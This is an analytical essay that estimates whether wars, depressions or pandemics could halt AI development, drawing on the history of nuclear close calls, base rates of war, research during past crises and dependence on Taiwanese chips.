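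The data included only 22 wars between states, so the evidence about them is weaker than the evidence about civil wars. But if the finding is right, any new war between states could become a very large one, even if it starts small. Therése Pettersson, who leads the Uppsala project, also told reporters that conflicts between states have the most potential to grow into deadlier wars. She linked their increase to a world with more centres of power and less effective diplomacy.

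If states now start wars twice as often as they did between 1823 and 2003, and those wars are as likely to grow as before, the chance of one on the scale of the Second World War also doubles, to about 1.1% a year, or 7% over six years and 24% over twenty-four. The Uppsala counts don't establish that wars now start twice as often, because they include conflicts with as few as 25 battle deaths in a year, while Clauset counted only wars with at least 1,000. The eight conflicts also weren't independent, since three involved Israel. A forecaster could reasonably raise the historical rate somewhat for the next few years, but two years of high counts are weak evidence about the 2040s.

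### Dangers with short records

Base rates are least informative about the newest dangers. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But even at a risk of 3.6% a year, there would have been a 5% chance of no such attack in the 81 years since. This record rules out only very high risks and cannot distinguish a risk of 1% a year from one of 0.01%. The crises that ended without disaster provide some further evidence.

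Nuclear weapons also make older wars a less reliable guide to the current risk. They may have made governments more afraid to fight one another, in which case a rate of war that includes 1914 and 1939 is too high. The peace between major powers since 1945 is consistent with either deterrence or luck. Nuclear weapons would also make a war between major powers far more destructive, so the risk of war halting AI development could be higher even if such wars are now less likely.

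Biologists first combined DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, and the tools for engineering a dangerous pathogen became cheap and widely available much more recently. So Marani and colleagues' data on four centuries of epidemics contain almost no information about the risk from engineered pathogens. Steinhardt argues that a technology's novelty alone is a poor reason to depart from the base rate, because none of the many technologies people have invented has yet killed 1% of humanity within a decade. He makes an exception for technologies that resemble the causes of past catastrophes. Engineered pathogens do resemble past causes, because they can copy themselves and spread through people who have no immunity.

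The record is shortest for the supply of chips. AI developers have depended on a few advanced factories, most of them in Taiwan, for little more than a decade, and no major war has disrupted those factories. This record therefore cannot show how likely a blockade or a short war around the island is to halt frontier AI development.

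## What close calls show about how often things turn out well

Forecasters can learn more from close calls than from the number of years without nuclear war, because close calls show what went wrong and what prevented a launch. But historians disagree about how close most of them came to disaster.

In *Too Close for Comfort*, a study from the British think tank Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) list 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which they believe someone nearly used nuclear weapons. They left out accidents with the weapons themselves, such as the one in 1961 when an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and a single low-voltage switch kept one of its hydrogen bombs from exploding. They warn that there may be many more incidents, because governments keep such events secret and little is public about China or North Korea.

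### Four episodes

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet Union sent four submarines armed with nuclear torpedoes towards Cuba. The captains had permission to fire them without new orders if depth charges broke open the hull. The US Navy planned to use small practice charges to force submarines to the surface, and Washington told Moscow this, but nobody warned the crews. When charges exploded around the submarine B-59, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow and thought war might already have started. According to an officer on board, he said they were going to "blast them now".

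In the usual account, the captain and the political officer on each of the other three submarines could have approved a launch between them, but on B-59 a third officer, Vasili Arkhipov, also had to agree. He persuaded Savitsky to surface and wait for instructions. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, point out that in other accounts Arkhipov calmed Savitsky down but the submarine was never close to firing.

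On 27 October, an American U-2 spy plane collecting air samples near the North Pole lost its way and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters chased it for 300 miles. Two American fighters took off from Alaska to escort it home, and because of the crisis they carried nuclear missiles instead of conventional ones. In theory only the president could authorise their use, but each pilot flew alone and could have fired by pressing a few buttons. McNamara, the defence secretary, did not hear that the U-2 was missing until it had almost run out of fuel. The U-2 glided clear of Soviet territory. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later wrote to President Kennedy that the plane could easily have been mistaken for a nuclear bomber.

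The American warning system failed twice in seven months, and both times a second set of sensors exposed the mistake. On 9 November 1979, an exercise tape left in the system at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, produced signs of a Soviet attack. Staff checked a separate radar network, which showed nothing. On 3 June 1980, a general telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, in the middle of the night to report 220 Soviet missiles, then rang again to correct the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when the general rang a third time to say that no other system had detected them. A faulty computer chip had caused the false alarm.

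On the night of 25 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to tell his superiors immediately, because they would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. He doubted the warning because a real first strike would probably have involved far more than five missiles, and because the system could not see the missiles' trails. He reported a false alarm and then had to wait 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. He later suggested that sunlight reflected from the Earth had set off the warning. Had he passed the warning on, someone higher up might still have concluded that it was false.

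On 25 January 1995, Norwegian scientists launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia a month earlier, but the letter apparently never reached the radar operators, who saw what looked like an American missile fired from a submarine. Within minutes President Yeltsin had one of the three briefcases used to authorise a nuclear launch. He and a senior general followed the rocket's path over the telephone for several minutes, until it was clear the rocket would land outside Russia. This happened even though the radar had worked properly and relations with the United States were much better than in 1983.

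### Luck or safeguards

Hatfield, a military officer, quotes McNamara's remark about the Cuban crisis that "we lucked out" and agrees that luck helped shape the outcome. Lewis and colleagues make the same argument about the nuclear age as a whole. In several of their cases, people prevented disaster by disobeying instructions, and there is no guarantee that others would do the same.

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist and one of the report's four authors, has taken the argument further. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he defines nuclear luck, which he thinks scholars have neglected even though political and military leaders have long acknowledged it. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he argues that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is dangerous. For example, a leader who believes that skill ended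 the last crisis may be more willing to start another.

Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, disagrees. He examined 37 episodes since 1945, including 12 technical incidents, and concluded that none came very close to nuclear war and that the people in charge had been careful, with rare exceptions.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as luck. Petrov's job was to judge whether warnings made sense, so his judgement looks like a safeguard that worked. But he was covering someone else's shift that night, and a more obedient officer might have passed the warning on. Similarly, B-59 had a rule requiring a third officer's consent, but only because Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, happened to be aboard.

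The safeguards reading fits the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 best. Designers had built separate sensors to catch this kind of error, and the sensors caught it. The reading also fits several less famous incidents on the Chatham House list. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, Israel's defence minister proposed preparing a nuclear demonstration, but Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. In 1991, the leaders of a failed coup in Moscow took President Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase, but the commanders of the nuclear forces maintained that they never risked losing control of the weapons.

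Luck seems to have mattered more in the U-2 incident, which the central government did not learn about until it was nearly over. Civilian control also looked weak in 1999, when India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, later said he had learned from President Clinton that his own army had moved nuclear warheads. His army chief, Pervez Musharraf, insisted that Sharif had known all about the operation in Kargil.

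Historians disagree about what the other side believed during some incidents. In November 1983, NATO practised a nuclear attack in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert. A Soviet intelligence officer working secretly for Britain reported that Moscow feared a real attack. But a general who worked at the Soviet General Staff at the time said nobody there had expected one. Able Archer may have been one of the most dangerous moments of the Cold War or a scare limited to parts of the intelligence services.

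### What a run of escapes can prove

Suppose every close call had the same, independent chance p of leading to nuclear war. The chance of escaping n times in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is reasonably consistent with the record, set this equal to 5%. Any higher value of p would make such a long run of escapes less than 5% likely. This gives a 95% upper bound of:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

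For 13 close calls, the bound is 21%. A best estimate also requires assuming how likely each value of p was before any close calls occurred. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n escapes and no failures, his rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next close call ends in failure, or 6.7% for n = 13.

The result depends on which incidents count. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016), Chatham House's later list, has 12 incidents instead of 13. Four of the original 13 occurred in October and November 1962 and were hardly independent, so counting them as one leaves ten. Baum and colleagues compiled 60 incidents, including many minor ones and the only actual nuclear war, the Second World War. In the table, these count as about 60 escapes. The table's last two columns show the chance per close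 call multiplied by the number of close calls per year since 1945.

| List | Close calls | Upper bound per close call | Laplace's estimate | Yearly upper bound | Yearly estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues, 1962 counted once | 10 | 26% | 8.3% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Lewis and colleagues, all incidents | 13 | 21% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Tertrais | 37 | 8% | 2.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Baum and colleagues | about 60 | 5% | 1.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% |

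A longer list of close calls means more occasions for war but a lower estimated risk on each, so the yearly figures hardly change. The yearly bound is also about the same as the 3.6% that comes from the 81 years without nuclear war alone. A count of close calls therefore adds almost nothing to a forecast of nuclear war unless the forecaster also judges how close each one came.

One way to estimate how likely a close call was to lead to war is to ask what else would have had to go wrong. If a false alarm could have caused a war only after three more checks failed, and each had an independent one-in-five chance of failing, the chance of war was 0.8%. But if the same mistake would have defeated all three checks, the chance was 20%. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the sensors were separate from the faulty equipment, which supports a lower estimate. In a confrontation like the Cuban missile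 crisis, fear and exhaustion might affect everyone in the chain of command at once, so their decisions would not be independent checks.

Even people who took part in the same crisis gave very different estimates of its danger. Kennedy thought the chance of war over Cuba had been between one in three and one in two. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later suggested that the risk of nuclear escalation might have been as high as one in a hundred. Baum and colleagues chose not to estimate any probabilities from their 60 cases because they think experts disagree too much about how close the incidents came to nuclear war.

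The absence of nuclear war slightly favors Tertrais's reading over Pelopidas's. For illustration, imagine a pessimist who thinks the ten separate close calls carried a 10% risk each and an optimist who thinks they carried 1%. The chance of escaping all ten was 35% if the pessimist is right and 90% if the optimist is right. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely to be right should now give the optimist about a 72% chance. That still leaves the pessimist a 28% chance, and the pessimist's figure implies a risk of roughly 1.2% a year, ten times the optimist's. The record is much stronger evidence against the claim that each close call carried a 50% risk, because the chance of escaping all ten would then have been about one in a thousand.

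### Samples that include the failures

A list of near misses contains only successes, because a crisis that ends in catastrophe is counted as a war instead. Using such a list to judge how well leaders handle crises is survivorship bias. Lists of nuclear near misses since 1945 leave out no nuclear wars, because there have been none. But any fair estimate of how often dangerous confrontations between major powers turn out well has to include the ones that turned out badly.

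Europe before 1914 shows that a run of averted wars can be misleading. The great powers had avoided a general war in crises over Morocco in 1905, Bosnia in 1908, Morocco again in 1911 and the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913. An analyst in the spring of 1914 could have listed these four close calls and concluded that diplomacy worked. On 28 June a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austrian throne, and a month later Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Russia mobilised two days after that, and by 4 August Germany, France and Britain were at war.

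After four crises that ended peacefully, the 95% upper bound on the chance of war in the next one was 53% and Laplace's estimate was 17%, so a careful analyst would not have ruled the war out. But the formula treats the crises as independent, and they weren't. Russia had backed down over Bosnia and was less willing to do so again. A peaceful outcome can make the next crisis more dangerous if it humiliates one side, or safer if it prompts precautions, such as the direct communications link that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis.

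In *Destined for War* (2017), the political scientist Graham Allison identified 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. If the rivalry between the United States and China belongs with these cases, the starting estimate for the chance of war would be an alarming 75%.

Critics, including the political scientist Steve Chan, object to how Allison chose and classified his cases. Rivalries that ended in war are better remembered than those that ended peacefully, so researchers are more likely to include them. Some of the wars also fit the pattern poorly. When Japan attacked the United States in 1941, its economy was several times smaller and it was not about to overtake its rival. Both cases since 1945 ended without war, compared with two of the 14 earlier ones. Nuclear deterrence might explain the difference, but two cases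 can't establish that.

The 75% is also the risk of war over a whole rivalry, and some rivalries lasted for generations. If a typical one lasted 50 years, the risk was about 2.7% a year, which gives 15% over six years and 49% over twenty-four. Those figures are still high, and any bias in Allison's choice of cases affects them too.

The International Crisis Behavior project counts individual crises rather than rivalries. It has recorded around 500 since 1918 in which leaders saw a threat to basic values, had limited time to respond and expected a greater chance of fighting. Most did not become full-scale wars. This can be consistent with Allison's figure, because one rivalry can produce many crises. If each crisis has a 10% chance of leading to war, a rivalry with 13 crises has about a 75% chance of at least one war.

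Using the same data, the political scientists Victor Asal and Kyle Beardsley found in 2007 that crises were less violent when more of the states involved had nuclear weapons. This supports Tertrais, since it suggests leaders are more careful when the stakes are higher. But there have been only a few dozen crises between nuclear powers, too few to show whether one in a hundred would end in nuclear war.

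The largest collection of cases of breakdown within a country comes from a historical crisis database built by Peter Turchin, Daniel Hoyer and their colleagues. In *End Times* (2023), Turchin drew on about a hundred cases. Around three-quarters led to revolution, civil war or both, and in about 60% the state was conquered or fell apart. Only a few societies avoided the worst through reform, including Britain, which extended the vote and repealed its grain tariffs in the decades after 1830, and Russia, which abolished serfdom in 1861.

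These shares probably make the outlook seem too bleak. Revolutions leave more evidence than reforms that prevent them, so a database of crises is likely to miss some of the successes. The results also depend on when the researchers stop counting. Russia's reforms look more successful if the count stops in 1881 than if it stops in 1917. Many of the states were agrarian empires that lacked the wealth and institutions of modern countries, and a crisis could last for decades. The database is a good reason not to assume that political crises usually end in reform, but it does not give a yearly rate at which political breakdown would stop AI development.

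### The anthropic shadow

Survivorship bias is extreme when a disaster would kill everyone who could record it. People can never look back on the extinction of their own species, however likely it was. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this gap in the evidence the anthropic shadow. They argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of disasters like asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions.

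If 1,000 copies of the Earth each faced a 1% yearly risk of nuclear war for eighty years, about 450 would avoid war. If any such war killed everyone, all the people alive at the end would live on planets that had no nuclear war in that time. The same would be true if the yearly risk were 3%, although only about 90 planets would be left. On this argument, the survivors cannot use their peaceful history to tell a low risk from a high one. Some philosophers reject this argument because finding yourself alive may be evidence that survival was likely.

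Now suppose a war kills half the population. If the risk of war is 1% a year, about 62% of the people alive at the end have a peaceful past, compared with about 16% if the risk is 3%. A peaceful history is therefore about 3.8 times as likely to be observed at the lower risk. It would be 5.1 times as likely without correcting for missing observers, so the correction weakens the evidence somewhat, even for a war that kills four billion people.

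Most disruptions that could halt AI development would kill a much smaller share of humanity. Billions of people would survive a war over Taiwan or a worldwide depression and leave detailed records of it, as survivors of both world wars did. The anthropic shadow is therefore a poor reason to think halting disruptions are much more common than the record suggests. It matters more when estimating the chance that transformative AI is never developed, since a disaster that killed everyone would end AI development permanently.

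### Yearly estimates of nuclear war

Some analysts use close calls to calculate a yearly risk of war by multiplying the rate of dangerous events by the chance that each one leads to war. Hellman's earlier analysis, from 2008, is the simplest example. He borrowed the method from engineers who study accidents at nuclear power plants. There was one Cuban missile crisis in the roughly fifty years of the Cold War, so he put the rate of similar crises at 2% a year. He then estimated that such a crisis had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that such use had a 10% to 50% chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of 0.02% to 0.5% a year.

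According to Vice, Hellman's 2008 analysis implied a 10% chance that an American child of the time would die from a nuclear weapon. Over eighty years, that is about 0.13% a year, within his range. The method is better suited to power plants, where a cooling pump either works or fails, than to crises, which vary in severity and depend on people's decisions at every stage. Hellman's 2% also rests on a single event.

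Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, studied a different path, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches missiles in response. They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the disaster and works back through the combinations of errors that could cause it. They treated false alarms and crises as Poisson processes, events that occur at random around a steady average rate. The yearly risk depends on how many alarms occur, how many still look real after checks, and how likely leaders are to launch when they believe one.

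There is some evidence for the first two quantities. American officers consider a warning in a series of conferences, each with more senior people than the last. Barrett and colleagues give figures for the conferences held between 1977 and 1983, but they had little other public data. There is no direct evidence for the last quantity, because no leader is known to have launched a nuclear attack in response to a false alarm. It matters a great deal whether leaders would launch only during a crisis. In 1995, at a calm time, Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open but waited.

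The model's median estimate was 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. The top of the range is 350 times the bottom, so the model mainly shows how uncertain the risk is.

| Estimate | Path to war | Yearly risk | Within 6 years | Within 24 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | A crisis like Cuba | 0.02–0.5% | 0.1–3% | 0.5–11% |
| Hellman, later | Any full-scale nuclear war | 1% (0.3–3%) | 6% (2–17%) | 21% (7–52%) |
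| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian response to a false alarm | 0.9% (0.02–7%) | 5% (0.1–35%) | 20% (0.5–82%) |

The lack of any such war so far is strong evidence against the highest figures. Barrett and colleagues assume that the current warning and launch systems date from about 1975. If the risk had been 7% a year since then, the chance of getting through those 51 years without a war would be only 2.5%, compared with 63% if the risk had been 0.9% a year.

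The estimates also overlap. A false alarm is most dangerous during a crisis, so adding Hellman's first figure to that of Barrett and colleagues would count some wars twice. Both medians, 1% and 0.9%, are well above the forecasting panels' rates. The models may overestimate the risk because they assign moderate probabilities to steps nobody has ever seen happen, and the panels may underestimate it because their members have lived through decades without a nuclear war.

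If the risk of nuclear war between the United States and Russia is 0.9% a year, the race formula gives a 7% chance that such a war comes before transformative AI when the AI's median arrival is six years away, and a 24% chance when it is twenty-four years away. If the risk is 0.1% a year, close to what Tertrais's reading would suggest, the chances fall to about 1% and 3%.

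## What past wars and depressions did to research and invention

A war or depression delays transformative AI only if it slows work on AI. The estimates so far have relied on guesses about how often that would happen, ranging from one disruption in twenty to three in four. Economists have measured how earlier disruptions affected research by counting scientific papers, patents and research staff before and after them.

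### Losing contact with other scientists

Before 1914, scientists in Europe and America read one another's journals and met at large congresses. The First World War split them into an Allied camp and a Central one, led by Germany and Austria-Hungary, and Allied scientists boycotted those from the Central camp until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured the break partly from the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on journals when they arrived. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war, about 500 days in 1917 and about 100 days in 1923. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

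The economists then compared scientists who had relied on the best work from the enemy camp, such as American biochemists, with scientists who had relied on the best work from home, such as American biologists. They defined the best work as the most-cited 1% of papers. Using 160 leading journals and a worldwide directory of university professors, they estimated that the biochemists' output fell by about 30% after 1914 compared with the biologists'. Scientists who lost access to foreign work also did less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations and coined fewer of the scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The declines were largest among the most productive scientists.

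Scientists went on citing the enemy's prewar papers about as often as before, so they probably hadn't seen the newer ones, rather than refusing to cite them out of patriotism. Iaria and colleagues also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research were no more likely than others to have died in the war. The result also held when they left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons.

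If a similar break cut the speed of AI research by 30% for as long as the work lasted, six years of work would take about eight and a half, and twenty-four years of work would take about thirty-four. The delay would be serious, but research would not stop. The true effect could be smaller, because AI researchers share papers over the internet and the leading companies already keep many of their methods secret, so they have less open exchange to lose than biochemists had in 1914. A war could still separate companies from their staff, since many researchers at American AI companies grew up in China.

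### Losing people and losing buildings

The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists in 1933, and Allied bombers later destroyed many university buildings. Some departments lost many scientists and others lost none, and bomb damage was just as uneven. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses these differences to compare the effects of the two kinds of loss. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's research output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the decline persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect did not last. Output fell much more in departments that lost star scientists.

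Germany's loss was greater than the world's, because many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad. In 2014 Waldinger, Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena estimated that American patenting rose by 31% in the research fields of German Jewish émigrés. Other refugees from fascism helped build the atomic bomb.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, scientists lost their state funding and inflation destroyed the value of their salaries. Many emigrated or left for business, and the number of researchers in Russia fell from about 800,000 in 1992 to about 426,000 in 2000. The economist Ina Ganguli studied a programme, funded by George Soros, that gave about $500 each to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists. Applicants needed a minimum number of publications, so she could compare people just above and just below the threshold. Among them, the grant more than doubled later publications and made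 scientists more likely to stay in research. Much of the decline therefore came from a lack of small sums of money for scientists who were still able and willing to work.

Other countries did not gain all the research that Russia lost in the 1990s. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that American mathematicians published less when Soviet émigrés arrived in their fields, because the number of university jobs and journal pages hardly grew. But frontier research continued, and American companies spread the internet around the world that decade. If only one leading country collapsed, AI development would probably slow there and continue in others.

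Waldinger's finding that people mattered more than buildings may not apply to AI. A chemist in the 1940s could move to another building and resume work with fairly modest equipment. An AI company that lost its data centres would keep its researchers but could not train a frontier model until it replaced the chips.

### Losing money

The Great Depression reduced the number of patents that Americans applied for, but companies hired more researchers. Applications fell 38%, from about 88,000 in 1929 to 55,000 in 1933. The Patent Office numbers applications in order, so these totals are the differences between the first serial numbers of successive years in USPTO's *Filing Years and Patent Application Serial Numbers Since 1882*. The table compares applications with the economic historian Alexander Field's counts of research and development staff. In *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*,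 Field (2026) argues that the 1930s were the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century.

| Year | US patent applications | Research and development staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | about 86,000 | 6,274 |
| 1933 | about 55,000 | 10,918 |
| 1940 | about 60,000 | 27,777 |

The two columns differ because the Depression affected independent inventors and large companies differently. In the 1920s independent inventors produced around 70% of American patents, and they needed local investors. Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2022), in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, compared counties where many banks suspended business with counties where fewer did. Patenting by independent inventors fell by 13% more in the harder-hit counties, and the gap lasted seventy years. Most of the lost patents were lower quality.

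Large companies in the same counties increased their patenting compared with large companies elsewhere. Much of this increase came from young and inexperienced inventors, who had also been the most likely to stop patenting on their own. Babina and colleagues think companies hired inventors who could no longer find backers. Comparing counties can't show what happened to the national total, but the broad trend was similar. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Happens to Innovation During an Economic Crisis?*, independent inventors' patents plunged in the 1930s and never recovered, while companies' patents fell much less.

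Field's main evidence for progress is total factor productivity, which is output compared with the combined labour and capital used to produce it. It rose by almost 3% a year between 1929 and 1941 in the private economy outside farming. He credits the growth of research, new roads and dams, and factories that replaced overhead shafts and belts with small electric motors. Most of the change to electric power had happened in the 1920s, so some of this growth came from earlier ideas and is weak evidence about research during the Depression. Staff numbers are more direct evidence. Companies more than quadrupled their research workforce between 1927 and 1940, despite years of mass unemployment.

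Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that a depression would have a 50% chance of delaying AI past 2043. A critic of their paper guessed 10%, which fits the 1930s better, but the 1930s are a single case, and research cost companies very little then.

### What governments pay for in wartime

During the Second World War, the US government's Office of Scientific Research and Development paid universities and companies to work on radar, penicillin and other technologies that it expected to help win the war. Gross and Sampat (*America, Jump-Started*, 2023) collected data on every invention the office funded. They found that its spending started clusters of technology companies across the country, with more high-tech start-ups and jobs, and that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. They think the clusters kept growing because inventors and companies benefited from being near others in their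 field. Some of this activity might otherwise have happened elsewhere, so a gain for one area is not necessarily a gain for the whole country.

Patent counts would miss much of this wartime research. By the Patent Office's numbering, applications fell from about 60,000 in 1940 to about 45,000 in 1943, well below the worst year of the Depression. But American scientists made very fast progress on radar and the atomic bomb during the war, much of it in secret, and engineers who might have filed ordinary patents were busy with war work.

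The war's productivity record is less favourable. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, estimates that total factor productivity in American manufacturing fell by 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948, after growing by about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941. The decline was steepest during the fighting, at 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945, according to Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*. Manufacturers had to switch suddenly from familiar goods to goods they had never made. They got better at building bombers and cargo ships with practice, but the United States stopped making most of these products soon after the war, so the skills had little lasting value.

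Wartime productivity is hard to measure because nobody knows what the weapons were worth. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the older B-24. If it was also three times as useful, factories that switched to it were producing more, but if it was only twice as useful, part of the higher price was inflation. To avoid this problem, Field mainly compares 1941 with 1948. He counts 1941 as a peacetime year because only about 5% of defence spending from 1940 to the end of the war had occurred by that December. The economist Robert Gordon still doubts the result, but Field (2008), in *The impact of the Second World War on US productivity growth*, had already found that productivity in the whole private economy outside farming grew more slowly between 1941 and 1948 than before or after.

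Field's findings are compatible with those of Gross and Sampat. He measured the efficiency of ordinary factories, while they followed inventions in the fields the government had chosen. A country can get worse at making most things while it advances quickly in a few. Technologies outside the chosen fields could be delayed, as commercial television was. American stations began regular commercial broadcasts in 1941, but the government stopped the production of television sets the next year, and most homes did not have one until the 1950s.

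Even a government that gives a programme priority can run out of materials. By April 1942 Japan had captured the plantations that supplied 97% of America's natural rubber, and the United States had almost no source of its own. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* describes how the shortage reduced productivity and military strength. Many people had foreseen the danger, and the government could have reduced it by stockpiling rubber, growing a desert shrub called guayule or making synthetic rubber. American factories made more than 700,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1944. They reached that scale within about two years because chemists already knew how to make it.

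### Research and chips during COVID-19

In April 2020 Kyle Myers and colleagues surveyed about 4,500 senior scientists in the United States and Europe. Their average working week had fallen from 61 hours to 54. Scientists in laboratory fields such as chemistry and biology had lost 30% to 40% of their research time, while mathematicians, economists and computer scientists had lost the least. By January 2021 working hours had largely recovered, but in a second survey, scientists who did not study COVID-19 reported starting about a third fewer projects in 2020 than in 2019. Fewer new projects could mean fewer discoveries several years later, which a count of papers from 2020 would not show.

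During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments again paid for the research they needed most. The US government ordered vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work, and companies developed vaccines and got them authorised within a year of the virus being identified.

Chip production grew throughout the pandemic. Worldwide chip sales rose by about 7% in 2020 and 26% in 2021. Carmakers still ran short of chips because they had cancelled orders in the spring of 2020, and by the time people started buying cars again, chipmakers had promised their capacity to computer and electronics companies. A fire at a Japanese factory and a winter storm in Texas made the shortage worse. Carmakers built millions fewer vehicles than they had planned, but Taiwan's advanced factories kept running and AI companies continued to train larger models. The shortage came mainly from a mistaken forecast of demand,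 so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a war closed those factories.

### Whether AI would follow the same pattern

In most of these cases, research continued where someone with money considered it urgent and the laboratories were far from the fighting. American radar and atomic research met both conditions. Basic science did worse, especially when it depended on foreign colleagues. Russian scientists had no wealthy sponsor at home and little money of their own.

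AI looks more like radar than like prewar biochemistry. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 because it considers them important to military power, and China has spent heavily on producing its own. If the two countries went to war, both governments would probably protect their AI programmes and might increase their funding. Many of the largest data centres are in the United States, far from any likely battlefield in Asia.

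Wartime governments can also decide that a technology will arrive too late to matter. In 1942 the German army reduced its support for nuclear weapons research because it did not expect a bomb in time to affect the war. AI would probably keep its funding if generals were already using it or expected much better systems soon. If transformative AI still looked twenty years away, a government might pay for AI that improved drones and code-breaking while long-term research lost staff and computing power.

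How much a war would delay transformative AI also depends on the kind of progress still required. If developers can get there mainly by using more compute and improving known methods, they need money and chips more than foreign ideas. If they need a new scientific insight, a war could slow them by cutting off access to foreign research. Iaria and colleagues found that losing access to the best foreign work hurt the most productive scientists most. People who expect transformative AI late often think such insights are missing, so they should expect a war to cause a longer delay. Their timelines also leave more years in which a war could start.

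AI also costs far more than the wartime programmes did. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost about $2 billion over several years, or around $30 billion in today's money. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one quarter of 2026 was about three times that. A government in a major war could still afford AI on this scale, given that American defence spending reached more than a third of national output in 1944. But money can't quickly replace the international network of companies that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them. The Manhattan Project got much of its uranium from abroad, but its engineers designed and built most of the equipment at home. A war that cut off chips could be more like the loss of rubber, except that engineers wouldn't already know how to make a substitute.

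In a depression the chip factories would still exist, but AI developers might be unable to pay for chips. Earlier research on the 1930s by Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas, which Babina and colleagues discuss, found that companies with their own laboratories suffered fairly little, except in industries that relied heavily on outside finance. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised much of their money from investors, while Google can pay for research from its advertising profits. A depression might therefore move AI development into the richest companies. Even they might buy fewer chips if advertising revenue collapsed, which would slow AI more than a similar cut in equipment would have slowed a chemistry laboratory in 1933.

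The history of research suggests that fewer disruptions would halt AI development than the earlier base-rate calculation assumed. If half of wars on the scale of the Second World War and one in ten worldwide depressions and severe epidemics caused a halt, the annual chance of a halt would be about 0.37% instead of 0.8%. The chance of a halt before transformative AI arrives would then fall from 6% to 3% if the median arrival is six years away, and from 20% to 11% if it is twenty-four years away. The one-half figure for wars is only a judgement, and it would be too low if most such wars closed Taiwan's chip factories for years.

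### A collapse of every leading country

In all these cases, at least one rich country or group of companies was able to continue research and invention. The United States escaped most of the destruction of both world wars, and Western Europe, North America and Japan remained prosperous when the Soviet Union collapsed. The Great Depression and COVID-19 reached every leading economy, but neither destroyed factories or killed a large share of the scientists. A nuclear war between the United States and China could do both in the two countries with the most advanced AI companies, and could also damage their main suppliers in Taiwan, Japan and Europe.

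These studies' methods also make them poor guides to such a war. Most compare people or places that a shock hit hard with others that it hit less. Iaria and colleagues, for example, removed any change that affected all scientists equally in a given year. If the First World War had also halved every scientist's output, their estimate of the effect of losing foreign research would not have included that drop.

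## How a war would cut the supply of AI chips

A war could slow all the leading AI developers at once without reaching every leading country, because the developers buy chips from the same few suppliers. Fighting around Taiwan might stop the delivery of new chips even if it left every American data centre intact.

### From chip design to data centre

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, designs its processors but owns no factories, so it depends mainly on TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for others. TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's advanced chips, and most of its factories are in Taiwan, according to *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026).

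TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Kumar describes a 2024 report that ASML can switch these machines off remotely and says the Netherlands has tested the switch in simulations of a Chinese invasion. Even undamaged factories might therefore produce nothing after an invasion. An article in a US Army journal has recommended bombing the factories so that China could not use them.

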